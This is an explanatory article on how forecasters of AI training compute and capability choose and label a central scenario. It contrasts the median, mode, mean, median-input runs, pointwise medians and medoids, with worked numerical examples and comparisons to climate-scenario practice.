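# Choosing and naming a central scenario in forecasts of AI compute and capability

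## What a reference scenario is and why forecasters name one

A reference scenario is the description of the future that a forecaster compares all the others against. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually have one, with a name such as "median", "base case", "default" or "business as usual". The name does not always match how the forecaster chose the scenario.

A typical forecast chart, hypothetical here, shows the computation used in the largest AI training run of each year from 2026 to 2030, on a logarithmic scale. A thousand grey lines start close together and spread out until the highest is several hundred times the lowest. One line near the middle is thick, blue, and labeled "median". Someone describing the chart in a sentence would probably describe the blue line. But that line could be the median of the thousand values in each year, a single run of the forecaster's model,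 or an extrapolation of the last decade's growth, and the chart would look much the same.

### What the lines measure and where they come from

The quantity on this chart is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication, roughly. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that may pose "systemic risks". The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) was Grok-3, which the company xAI released in February 2025. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.)

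Forecasters like training compute for two reasons. Models trained with more of it tend to score higher on tests of ability, so it is a rough proxy for what AI can do. Forecasters can also estimate its components separately: how much a developer spends on hardware, how much computation each dollar of hardware buys, and how long training lasts. But compute is only an input to capability. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which relies heavily on compute trends, acknowledges that these trends cannot show when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs any cognitive task at the level of a skilled human, will arrive, because nobody knows how much compute it would take.

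The other quantity that AI forecasters often extrapolate is a model's time horizon, which is a more direct measure of ability. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If a model succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled programmer two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours, even if the model finishes in four minutes. (The term does not refer to how far ahead a forecast looks.) METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, maintains the best-known series for coding tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extends that series to the point where AI could do all the coding work of a leading developer. Its forecasters have to guess how long a time horizon that would require.

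A set of lines like the thousand on the chart is an ensemble, and each line is a trajectory, or run. Forecasters can produce an ensemble by varying the inputs to one model. The AI Futures Project does this by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain input, runs the model and stores the result. Forecasters can also run several models on the same question or collect several people's judgements. In March 2025, Epoch AI asked 13 of its own staff how much the largest training run of 2028 would cost, and collected a median, a 10th percentile and a 90th percentile estimate from each.

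Climate researchers sort their ensembles in a similar way, by whether the runs differ in starting conditions, in the settings of one model or in the model itself. The *Glossary* of the IPCC (Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, cautions that errors shared by all the runs do not show up in the spread between them. This applies to any such set, so forecasts can agree closely and still be wrong. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, corrects for this by hand. With his inputs, the model gave a median date of late 2030 for fully automated coding, but he moved it to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data.

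### Why one line gets a name

In climate research, one reason is that Earth system models, which simulate atmosphere, ocean and land together, need so much computing time that research groups can run only a few scenarios. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out seven for the coming round of climate simulations. Teams that model the economy and the energy system were responsible for supplying alternative numerical versions of each scenario, and a working group selected one per scenario as the "marker" to feed into the climate models. A marker scenario is thus a single run that represents a class of similar ones.

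That reason hardly applies to AI forecasts, because their models are small. The AI Futures Project's model, for example, is on a public website where visitors can change the inputs and see new results. Forecasters who still highlight one scenario do so for some other reason.

Forecasters may name a reference scenario because they need a comparison case. To claim that a policy would cut emissions by a tenth, or that a chip shortage would delay some level of training compute by a year, a forecaster has to state what would happen otherwise. The comparison case does not have to be likely, or even possible. For example, the IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* notes that researchers who study how much of past warming humans caused may use as their reference a history without human greenhouse gas emissions.

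A central scenario also provides a single figure for headlines. The summary of Epoch AI's study of model counts gives "over 200" models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. That figure comes from the scenario it labels "median", while the two alternatives give 61 and 528. Reporting the range instead would have made the summary less concise but arguably more informative.

Planners also have a reason to want a single forecast. An electricity company has to decide how many transformers to order, so it would want one figure for demand. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, advises government planners against relying on a single forecast. It compares forecasts of AGI to contingencies in defence planning. A ministry prepares for a war over Taiwan because the war is plausible and would be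 very damaging, without waiting for agreement on the probability. The advice suits decisions where being unprepared is the main danger. It helps the electricity company less, because the company still has to choose how many transformers to order.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

The IPCC's definitions of "forecast", "projection" and "scenario" apply to AI with little change. A forecast, or prediction, estimates what will actually happen, usually with probabilities. A projection calculates what would happen under certain assumptions, which may not hold. A scenario is a plausible, internally consistent description of how the future may develop. The IPCC does not count scenarios as predictions or forecasts, but AI forecasters are less strict about this, and some attach probabilities to their scenarios.

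A projection is a conditional statement, and readers can easily overlook the condition. An example is "If training compute grows fourfold every year, the largest run in 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much as the largest run in 2025." This is arithmetic (4^5 = 1,024), so it stays true even if investment collapses in 2027 and compute grows much more slowly. A forecast also has to include how likely the condition is. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that compute will pass some level if the trend holds, and 60% sure that the trend will hold. The probability that compute passes that level is then 54%, plus the probability that the trend breaks and compute passes it anyway. A reader who sees only the 90% figure will be far too confident.

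*AI in 2030* projects that, if current trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will have 1,000 times the training compute of the leading models when it was written. Epoch AI also argues at length that the trends will probably continue, examining investment, data, chips and electricity. Together the two claims make a forecast, and a critic can attack either one. Many published projections include only the conditional claim, so readers have to judge for themselves whether the trends will continue.

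Forecasters sometimes know that a projection's condition is false. All seven of the new climate scenarios leave out the damage that climate change would do to farming, energy use and economic growth. Van Vuuren and colleagues omit it on purpose, because other researchers will use the scenarios to calculate that damage and would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. They accept that they can therefore call a scenario plausible only on the assumption that warming does no harm, and that this limitation matters most for the scenarios with the most warming.

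Three labels for the singled-out line need some care:

- "Reference" describes a job: other scenarios are compared with this one. The word carries no claim about likelihood.
- "Baseline" has a narrower use in climate work, for a scenario with no climate policy or with only the policies already in place or planned. The IPCC treats it as a kind of reference scenario. "Business as usual" is a looser label for a similar idea, and according to the same glossary researchers now use it less than they did. It leaves open which practices continue.
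- "Central" means only that the scenario sits in the middle of a range. There are several kinds of middle.

### Five meanings of "central"

A forecaster who calls a line central, or uses a word that readers take in that sense, could mean any of the following.

- The median outcome is the value that reality is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) has a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, inside a 90% interval that runs from 103 to 306.
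- The most likely outcome, or mode, is the single value with the highest probability. A forecaster may give 2029 a 20% chance of being the year in which some milestone falls, more than any other year gets, and still think that 2029 will probably be wrong.
- The median-input run is what a model produces when the forecaster sets every input to its own median. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE, a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, gives 2034 as the date of AGI when run in this way.
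- The continuation of a trend is what follows if a past rate of growth persists. Epoch AI's thousandfold increase in training compute by 2030 is an example.
- The continuation of present policy is what follows if governments keep their current measures and add none. The Medium scenario of Van Vuuren and colleagues holds climate policy where it stood in 2025, and leaves out national pledges that have no actual policy behind them.

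The median and the most likely outcome are claims about probability, and the forecaster can turn out to be badly calibrated about them. A median-input run shows what a model produces when its inputs are set to their medians, which may or may not be close to the median of all the model's runs. A continued trend or a frozen policy is an assumption, and it has no probability until someone assigns one. Van Vuuren and colleagues explicitly say that readers should not take their Medium scenario as "most likely", although readers could easily infer that from its name and its place in the middle of the chart.

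Continuing a trend can also differ from keeping current policy. If governments have tightened climate policy year after year, a scenario that freezes policy in 2025 departs from the trend. "Business as usual" could fairly describe either that scenario or one in which policy keeps tightening.

In practice the meanings overlap. Epoch AI's "median" scenario for model counts extrapolates trends. The figure of 165 models above is a true median, but that forecast also extrapolates current trends, so its interval may leave out much of the chance that those trends stop. Forecasters have also argued over whether a story such as AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, should follow the most likely date or the median one.

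### Climate scenarios as a comparison

Disputes about central scenarios in AI forecasting are recent, and few of the forecasts have reached their target dates. Climate research has a much longer record. The IPCC's assessments have drawn on successive sets of shared scenarios since the 1990s. These scenarios reach people far outside the groups that make them, including local officials who plan for floods and analysts in climate finance, most of whom never see the modelling assumptions. In one well-documented misreading, a high-emissions pathway called RCP8.5 was treated for years as the expected future.

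The comparison with climate scenarios is weak in at least two ways, one of which is the time span. The new climate scenarios run to 2100, with simplified extensions to 2500, whereas the AI forecasts above mostly stop at 2028 or 2030. AI forecasters therefore find out sooner if they were wrong, and people have less time to get used to a label. Delays also matter more for AI forecasts. In the previous round of climate scenarios, about five years passed between the first modelling of emissions in 2015 and the last climate simulations in 2020, by which time the scenarios' opening years had already passed. A delay that long would take up the whole of an AI forecast that runs from 2025 to 2030.

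The comparison with climate modelling is also weak because AI forecasters have no agreed model, whereas climate research groups base their simulations on shared physics. The AI Futures Project writes that there is "nothing close to an expert consensus" on when AGI will arrive, and that only some of the values in its own model come from data, while the rest are intuitive guesses. Sarma and colleagues consider the field immature, with few resolved forecasts to check accuracy against. They want its influential models to undergo the kind of adversarial testing that climate models get.

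This second difference matters less than it appears to, because researchers apply the physics only after they have projected emissions. Those projections depend on assumptions about population, technology, prices and politics, for which there is no agreed physical model either. Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and attach no probabilities to their seven scenarios. Forecasting training compute has much in common with projecting emissions, and the misreading of RCP8.5 was about an emissions pathway.

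## Mean, median and most likely outcome of a skewed forecast

If a forecaster's probabilities are symmetric around a single peak, the mean, median and mode (the most likely value) are equal, so it makes no difference which one a central scenario follows. Forecasts of dates are usually lopsided, because a future milestone cannot arrive before today but can be delayed by decades. The probabilities then have a short early tail and a long late one, and the three statistics can be years apart.

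### A milestone with a median of four years

Suppose a forecaster thinks that the time until some milestone follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. The median, m, and the standard deviation of the logarithm, s, determine the distribution. If m = 4 years and s = 0.8, roughly two-thirds of the probability lies between 4 ÷ e^0.8 ≈ 1.8 years and 4 × e^0.8 ≈ 8.9 years.

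The mean of this distribution is m·exp(s²/2), or 5.5 years. It is later than the median because the small chance of a very long wait raises the average. The chance of waiting more than 11 years is one in ten. The mode, where the density peaks, is m·exp(−s²), or 2.1 years. It is earlier than the median because a bell curve in the logarithm spreads probability over ratios of time. The ratio between one year and two is the same as the ratio between four and eight, but the first interval is only a quarter as long, so its probability is more concentrated.

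The probability that the milestone has arrived by the mode is Φ(−s), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For s = 0.8 this is 21%, so a forecaster who gives the mode as the "most likely" date also gives a 79% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by then.

That percentage depends only on the spread. If the forecaster became less sure and raised s to 1.2, with the median still at four years, the mode would fall to 0.9 years and the mean would rise to 8.2. Someone who followed only the most likely date would think the forecaster now expected the milestone much sooner, even though only the uncertainty had grown.

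The mode also depends on how the forecaster divides up time. In the example, the most likely whole year is the third, with a 17% chance, against 15% for the second and 14% for the fourth. The chance that the milestone has arrived is 19% when that year begins and 36% when it ends, so "by the most likely year" is ambiguous. If the forecaster plots the same distribution on a logarithmic time axis, the peak moves to four years, but the median stays the same. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, notes that quantiles such as the median correspond to the same outcomes after any rescaling that preserves order.

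Modes can also jump. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that asked AI experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in forecasting) how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the level that superforecasters most often chose as most likely rose by one, from "technology of the decade" (38% of them) to "technology of the century" (43%). Their mean expected level rose by only 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. A report of the same answers could therefore describe a large change or a small one, depending on which measure it used.

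### How the penalty for error picks the statistic

The best single number for a forecaster to give depends on the penalty for being wrong, which statisticians call a loss function or scoring function. The best number is the one with the lowest expected penalty.

With absolute error, the penalty is the size of the miss, and the best answer is the median. Moving the forecast one day later shrinks the miss by a day if the event comes after the forecast, and increases it by a day if the event comes before. Moving it later therefore reduces the expected penalty until the event is equally likely to come before or after the forecast, which is the median. With squared error, a miss of ten years counts a hundred times as much as a miss of one year, so the long late tail matters more and the best answer is the mean.

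The mode is roughly the best forecast for someone who cares only about an exact hit. As Gneiting points out, this is not strictly true, because a continuous date has no chance of matching a forecast exactly and the score has to allow some tolerance. The best forecast is then the midpoint of the interval of that length that holds the most probability, which approaches the mode as the tolerance shrinks.

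For the four-year example, the results are as follows.

| Forecast given | Chance that the milestone has arrived by then | Chance of a hit within six months either way | Average miss | Root-mean-square miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, 2.1 years | 21% | 17% | 3.7 years | 6.2 years |
| Median, 4.0 years | 50% | 12% | 3.2 years | 5.4 years |
| Mean, 5.5 years | 66% | 8% | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |

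A different statistic does best in each of the last three columns, but the differences are small compared with the errors. A forecast this uncertain will usually be off by years whichever statistic the forecaster picks.

A mismatch between the statistic forecast and the score used to judge it can make an informed forecaster look worse than an uninformed one. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew how the prices arose and always gave the true mean. Another gave 0.05 every day. The constant forecast had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 compared with 0.97, because the prices were so skewed that their median was less than half their mean. A third forecaster, who knew as much as the first but gave the median, had an average error of 0.86.

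Some common scores have less obvious best answers. Absolute percentage error divides the miss by the actual outcome, so it heavily penalizes a forecast of four years when the event comes in one. In a 2007 survey that Gneiting cites, 44% of respondents used it to judge business forecasts. For a lognormal distribution, its best answer is m·exp(−s²), which is 2.1 years here, the same as the mode. Some medical statisticians have suggested a different standard for predictions of survival time, which counts a forecast as a hit if it is right to within a factor of two. Under that standard the best answer is four years, which has a 61% chance of a hit, compared with 48% for the mode.

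These penalties treat all users alike, but users have different needs. If every year of waiting costs a company the same amount, its expected cost is the yearly cost times the mean, so it should budget for 5.5 years. Someone betting on the exact date should pick 2.1 years. A planner who has to be ready in time may need a different number from the mean, median or most likely outcome. If each year of being unprepared is nine times as bad as each year of being ready too soon, the best time to plan for is 1.4 years, when there is a 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10% chance that the event has already happened.

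All of these people read the same published central scenario, so no single choice of centre can suit them all. The median is a reasonable default for a general audience because it has the simplest meaning and marks the same outcome on a linear or logarithmic scale, but preparing only for the median would leave the planner unprepared about half the time.

Vague requests for a forecast add to the confusion. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observed that people asked only to "predict" an outcome may report a mean, a mode, a median or some other quantile. He recommends publishing the whole distribution where possible, and otherwise naming the statistic or the score before anyone forecasts. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) also recommends matching the score to the statistic, and works out the details for a penalty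 that grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones.

### When the event may never happen

The example so far assumes that the milestone eventually arrives. Suppose instead that the forecaster gives a 15% chance that it never does, and keeps the same lognormal curve for the other 85%. The overall chance of arrival by any date is then 0.85 times the lognormal chance. The median rises to about 4.8 years, when the lognormal chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.85 = 58.8% and the overall chance reaches 50%. The mean becomes infinite, because there is a 15% chance of an infinite wait. The mode stays at 2.1 years, but the chance of arrival by then falls to 18%.

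The median rises quickly as the chance of "never" increases. It is 6.3 years with a 30% chance and 8.7 years with 40%, and at 50% there is no finite median either. Adding a chance of "never" changes the late end of the forecast far more than the early end. With a 15% chance, the planner's 10th percentile moves only from 1.4 years to 1.5, but the 90th percentile, which was 11 years, no longer exists because the event has only an 85% chance of ever happening.

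Surveys often handle this by asking separately whether the event will happen by some distant date and, if it does, when. The Forecasting Research Institute did so when it surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year in which they would expect this if it happened. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

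The median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 50% = 40%, although a reader who sees "experts' median: 2050" will probably think it is 50%. The overall median is the date by which the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. This is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so the date is around 2057. The superforecasters gave the same 80% and a conditional median of 2047, which must also be several years earlier than their overall median.

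The panel's quartiles imply a spread close to the 0.8 in the four-year example. If a lognormal curve fit the experts' dates reasonably well, the most likely year would fall in the late 2030s, more than a decade before the conditional median. A headline writer could therefore report the same answers as "late 2030s", "2050" or "2057".

The figure of 2057 is only rough, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate questions, and the middle person on one need not be the middle person on the other. Take three hypothetical panelists:

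- Ana gives a 95% probability and a conditional median of 2035.
- Ben gives 80% and 2060.
- Chloe gives 50% and 2050.

The panel medians are 80% and 2050, a pair that nobody on the panel gave. Ana's own overall median is just after 2035, Ben's is some years after 2060, and Chloe's is 2100, since only half of her probability falls before then. The middle one is Ben's, which may be well after the date that someone would calculate from the panel medians. Only the individual answers can settle how large the error is. (How to pool forecasters is a separate problem.)

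The same survey also has an unconditional median. The median expert gave a 50% probability that, in 2030 or earlier, an AI model would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. A chart showing this 2030 date and the conditional 2050 date on one timeline would mix two kinds of median.

### Setting every input to its median

The quick way to get a central result from a model is to run it once with every input set to its median. The slower way is to run a Monte Carlo simulation and take the median of the outputs. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project warns that the two results sometimes differ significantly.

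The median output equals the output calculated from the median inputs when there is one input and the output always rises with it, or when the output is a product of independent lognormal inputs. Suppose that training compute is spending times computation per dollar, and that these two inputs are independent and lognormal. The logarithm of training compute is then the sum of two independent, normally distributed logarithms, so it is also normally distributed, and its median is the sum of their medians. Median training compute is therefore median spending times median computation per dollar.

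Running a model with median inputs does not generally give the median of a sum. If two independent lognormal quantities each have median 10 and s = 1, the run gives 20, but the median of their sum is between 24 and 25. The median is higher because a very large value of either quantity raises the total by more than a very small value lowers it.

The error from using median inputs can be larger when the outcome depends on thresholds. For example, a data centre might open on time only if the permit, the transformers and the chips all arrive on time, each with an independent 70% chance. The median outcome for each is "on time", so the median-input run has the data centre opening on schedule. But the chance of that is 0.7³ ≈ 34%, so the median outcome is a delay.

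Minimums are the most relevant case for compute forecasts, since a training run can be no larger than its tightest constraint allows. If a run has four independent limits on its size, each lognormal with median 10 (in any unit) and s = 1, setting every limit to its median gives a run of size 10. But the smallest limit is at least 10 only if all four are at or above their medians, which has a probability of 1 in 16, or about 6%. The median of the smallest limit is the value that each limit exceeds with probability 0.5^(1/4) ≈ 84%, because all four then exceed it with probability one half. That value is 10·exp(−0.998), or about 3.7. The run meant to be central is therefore almost three times the median outcome and lies at the 94th percentile of the model's outputs.

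This result depends heavily on the four limits being independent. If they always rose and fell together, the smallest would have a median of 10 and the quick method would be right. Real constraints are somewhere between these extremes.

### Epoch AI's four constraints

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024) examines four limits on training runs: electric power, chip manufacturing, data and latency. Latency matters because some training steps must follow one another, so even unlimited hardware could not finish an arbitrarily large run in a few months. The study concludes that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be technically feasible by 2030, but leaves open whether developers will spend the money. Epoch AI, which published it, gives an 80% range for the largest run that each limit would allow.

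| Limit | 80% range for the largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ (median 9 × 10²⁹) |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

The text also estimates the power limit using one central guess per step, which is close to using the median of each input. American data centres had about 40 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, which would grow by 15% a year to about 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, giving that run about 8 GW.

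Because this chain includes a subtraction, its result is sensitive to the assumed growth rate. With growth of 10% a year instead of 15%, only about 11 GW would remain for AI, and with 20%, about 59 GW. The 80% share for training is also uncertain. In a later analysis of power demand, Epoch AI estimated that the current split was roughly equal between training, experiments and inference (running finished models). Using a third instead of 80% would reduce the 8 GW to about 3 GW, although the 2024 study assumed that companies would concentrate their capacity on training when a large run began.

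Epoch AI produced its published ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. The researchers estimated a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for each input, fitted a distribution to them and drew samples from all the distributions. They also correlated related inputs. For example, they assumed a rank correlation of 0.5 between growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production, because they reasoned that large investments in chips would come with large investments in power.

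The chip inputs look reasonable so far. The study assumed that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and the performance of new chips by 44%, so the total computing power of each year's chips would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page that collects its newer findings, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is a little above the middle of that range.

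Within the power estimate, the researchers combined distributions as a minimum requires. They took the distributional minimum of the run sizes that the power supply and the network links between data centres would each allow, then the distributional maximum of that result and the largest run possible on a single campus. They do not explain how they got from the four separate limits to the joint figure of 2 × 10²⁹.

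That figure can be read in at least three ways. It could be roughly the result of setting the inputs to their medians, since it is the logarithmic midpoint of the power range, the lowest of the four midpoints. It could be an extrapolation of the historical trend, since a training run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, multiplied by 4.1 every year for six years, comes to roughly 2 × 10²⁹. Or it could be the median of a joint simulation. The study concludes that the constraints "still permit" growth of fourfold a year, which best fits the second reading, with the trend as the forecast and the four limits as a check on it.

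A rough calculation that treats the four ranges as lognormal and independent, with medians at their midpoints, gives a median of about 1 × 10²⁹ for the smallest limit, half the published figure of 2 × 10²⁹. The chance that all four limits allow the published figure is then about one in three. If the limits were perfectly correlated, the median would be 2 × 10²⁹ and the chance one in two. The correlations in Epoch AI's model would presumably put both values between these extremes.

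Neither figure alone would justify the word "likely". But the researchers describe their estimates as conservative. They assume that the power supply will grow no more than utilities and independent analysts forecast, and they leave out synthetic data (training material that AI models generate). Anyone who agrees that these assumptions are too cautious would raise all the numbers. Epoch AI's 2025 report on AI in 2030 still listed shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a departure from the trend.

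If the largest run grows fourfold a year, a factor-of-two error in its projected size amounts to only six months of progress. Mistaking a one in three chance for a likely outcome is more serious, because an investor or a grid operator would treat the two quite differently.

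## From yearly medians to a single path

A line drawn through the correct median for each year can differ from every run of the forecasting model. Suppose the forecasting model produces three runs, each giving the training compute of the largest AI model in three successive years.

| Run | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Growth in year 2 | Growth in year 3 | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
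| A | 3 | 4 | 20 | 1.3× | 5× | 27 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 12 | 10× | 1.2× | 23 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 15 | 1.5× | 5× | 20 |
| Median of the column | 2 | 4 | 15 | 1.5× | 5× | 23 |

The line through 2, 4 and 15 is the pointwise median, which joins the medians of the separate dates. Its first and last values come from C and its middle value comes from A, so it matches none of the runs. The medians in the bottom row are also inconsistent with one another. The line doubles from 2 to 4, but the median growth in year 2 is 1.5×. It then grows 3.75× from 4 to 15, but the median growth for that step is 5×. The three yearly medians add up to 21, while the median total is 23.

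Each number in the row is a correct median, but reading the row as one future is a mistake. Readers can easily make it when a thick line on a chart connects the numbers. A median-input run avoids this problem because it follows the model's equations from beginning to end, although it may lie far from the middle of the outputs.

### Jumps, peaks and totals

In all three runs, compute grows at least fivefold in one year and by 50% or less in another. The median line has neither kind of year. An investor who saw only that line would not prepare for a near-stall, although every run contains one.

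Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) describe the same effect in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, a study of general-purpose models for forecasting time series. Taking a mean or median at each step removes quick fluctuations and keeps slow movements, so the line is smoother than the individual paths. They point out that the smoothness is mathematically correct. It misleads only people who want to know what a typical future would look like.

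The choice of statistic affects how much a jump blurs. *Curve Boxplot* (Mirzargar, Whitaker and Kirby, 2014) shows 35 lines, nearly all of which jump once but at slightly different points. Their pointwise mean looks very different from all of them. The pointwise median preserves jumps of equal size better, because it stays at the old level until half of the lines have jumped and then jumps too.

A line of medians does much worse with a temporary rise. Suppose there are ten equally likely epidemics, each of which fills 100 hospital beds for only one week, and each in a different week. In any given week, at least nine of the ten fill no beds, so the median and the 75th percentile are both zero. A hospital manager who looked only at these two lines would see no need for beds.

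Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020) raise a similar objection in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*. They argue that the standard way of summarizing epidemic simulations, which calculates statistics separately at each date, makes the extremes look smaller than they are and systematically hides critical information about the epidemic. The effect would usually be weaker than in the example of the ten epidemics, because real epidemics last longer than a week and their curves overlap.

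Training compute may never have a peak of this kind, at least if a forecaster tracks the largest model so far. But a data centre's power demand and a company's spending on chips can fall as well as rise. If spending spiked at a different time in every run, the yearly medians could hide all the spikes.

Adding up the yearly medians does not give the median of the total either, as we saw earlier with sums of skewed quantities. This matters to anyone paying for the whole period, such as a company financing three years of training.

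### Medians of several variables

Forecasts often cover several quantities at once, and their medians may not fit together even within a single year. Suppose that the runs of another model have the following values:

- One run spends $2 billion and gets 9 units of compute per billion, so it ends up with 18 units.
- Another spends $5 billion at 2 units per billion, for a total of 10.
- The last spends $10 billion at 3 units per billion, for a total of 30.

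The median spending is $5 billion, the median rate is 3 units per billion and the median compute is 18 units. Each comes from a different run, and $5 billion at 3 units per billion buys only 15. (With independent lognormal inputs and a large ensemble the product would come out right, as explained earlier, but most models have more to them than one multiplication.)

Adding capability creates another possible mismatch. The run with the median date for some ability might be one in which better algorithms made up for low spending. A table of median compute, median spending and median capability can therefore combine values that are inconsistent with the model's own equations. A policy analyst who used the table to estimate how much compute a given capability requires would be combining numbers from different runs.

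### Percentiles by date and whole paths

A quantile forecast gives percentiles for each date, whereas a trajectory forecast gives complete simulated paths. The paths determine the percentiles, but recovering the paths from the percentiles requires further assumptions.

Suppose that chips have a 50% chance of being scarce in each of the next two years. If scarcity always lasts, the chance of two scarce years in a row is 50%. If the two years are independent, it is 25%. If scarcity in one year always produces a glut in the next, it is zero. The yearly probabilities are the same in all three cases. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove more generally that any continuous distributions a forecaster gives for two or more dates can be linked in several ways, which give different probabilities for events that depend on the whole path.

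Uncertainty bands have the same limitation. When a chart shows a 90% interval for each of five years, the chance that the actual path stays inside all five is 90% if the years always move together and 59% (0.9^5) if they are independent. The chart does not show which case applies.

Forecasters who use Monte Carlo simulation already have paths that link the values at different dates, and they omit those links only when they publish percentiles without the runs. A survey that asks people just for a median and an interval at each date never collects the links.

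Two recent studies measured how much these links improve forecasts. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) took forecasts from three general-purpose models on 14 tasks with several variables each. For every variable and date, it kept the set of forecast values the same and changed only how they were joined into paths. With 100 paths, linking the values by their historical correlations improved a score for patterns over time by about 22% compared with random pairing. It improved a score for patterns between variables by about 5%, though not on every task, and a broader score for the whole forecast by only 2.5%. A forecaster who checked only the broader score could easily miss that the values were badly linked.

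The other study, *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), forecasts the electricity demand of AI hardware using power measurements from a cluster of 448 graphics processors. Its best model was well calibrated at each step, with 90% intervals that contained about 88% of the outcomes. But the model's errors were strongly correlated from one step to the next, so if demand was higher than forecast in one hour, it was usually higher than forecast in the next hour too.

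When the researchers built paths by drawing each step separately, they lost this correlation, and simulated demand fluctuated far more than real demand. They used the paths to decide how much reserve power an operator should hold for the coming day, aiming for a shortage on 10% of occasions. These paths led to a reserve of 9.4 kilowatts and shortages on 3.3% of occasions, so the operator would have paid for more reserve than the target required. Rearranging the same forecasts to follow the pattern of past errors reduced the reserve to 7.6 kilowatts, with shortages on 7.6% of occasions. Across forecasts of one hour, four hours and a day, the rearrangement cut costs by 7.4% to 10.6%.

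This error is the opposite of the one in the epidemic study. A line of medians is too smooth, but paths assembled from separate draws are too jagged, which led the operator to buy too much protection. The savings are weak evidence about AI forecasts for 2030, because the cluster used only about 31 kilowatts on average, the data came from 2021, and the forecasts covered at most a day ahead. Yao and colleagues could also learn the links from months of past errors, whereas yearly forecasts of AI compute have very few past errors to learn from.

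### Choosing an actual run

A forecaster who wants a single consistent path can pick one run from the ensemble, as climate researchers do with their marker runs. But it is difficult to decide which run is in the middle, because paths that cross have no natural order the way single numbers do.

One candidate is the medoid, the run with the smallest total distance to all the others. If distance means the absolute difference in compute, added up over the three years, A and B are 16 units apart (2 + 6 + 8), A and C are 7 apart, and B and C are 11 apart. C has the smallest total, 7 + 11 = 18, so it is the medoid. Measuring distance in a different quantity can change which run is the medoid.

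| What the distance compares | Sum for A | Sum for B | Sum for C | Medoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in all three years | 23 | 27 | 18 | C |
| Compute in year 2 only | 7 | 13 | 8 | A |
| Three-year total | 11 | 7 | 10 | B |

Each of the three runs is the most central by one of these measures. A forecaster who says only that a scenario is "the most representative run" hasn't said which measure they used, and that choice determines which run they pick.

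The choice of medoid can also depend on the scale. C is the medoid of these three runs on a logarithmic scale too, but that would change if its compute in year 2 were 1 instead of 3, making the run 2, 1, 15. In absolute differences C would still be the medoid, with a sum of 22 against 25 for A and 29 for B. On a logarithmic scale, distance depends on ratios, so adding distances is equivalent to multiplying ratios. A differs from B by factors of 3, 2.5 and 1.67, whose product is 12.5, and from the new C by factors of 1.5, 4 and 1.33, whose product is 8. The total for A is therefore 12.5 × 8 = 100, compared with 200 for C and about 313 for B, which makes A the medoid. The scales disagree because changing 3 to 1 is a difference of only 2 units but a factor of 3. The pointwise median is still 2, 4, 15.

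For training compute, a logarithmic scale seems the better default. If compute grows fourfold a year, the last year of a five-year forecast accounts for three-quarters of the total. On a linear scale, a run could therefore be selected simply because it ends near the median, even if its path in earlier years is very unusual. A linear scale may be more appropriate for electricity or spending, because someone has to supply the absolute amounts.

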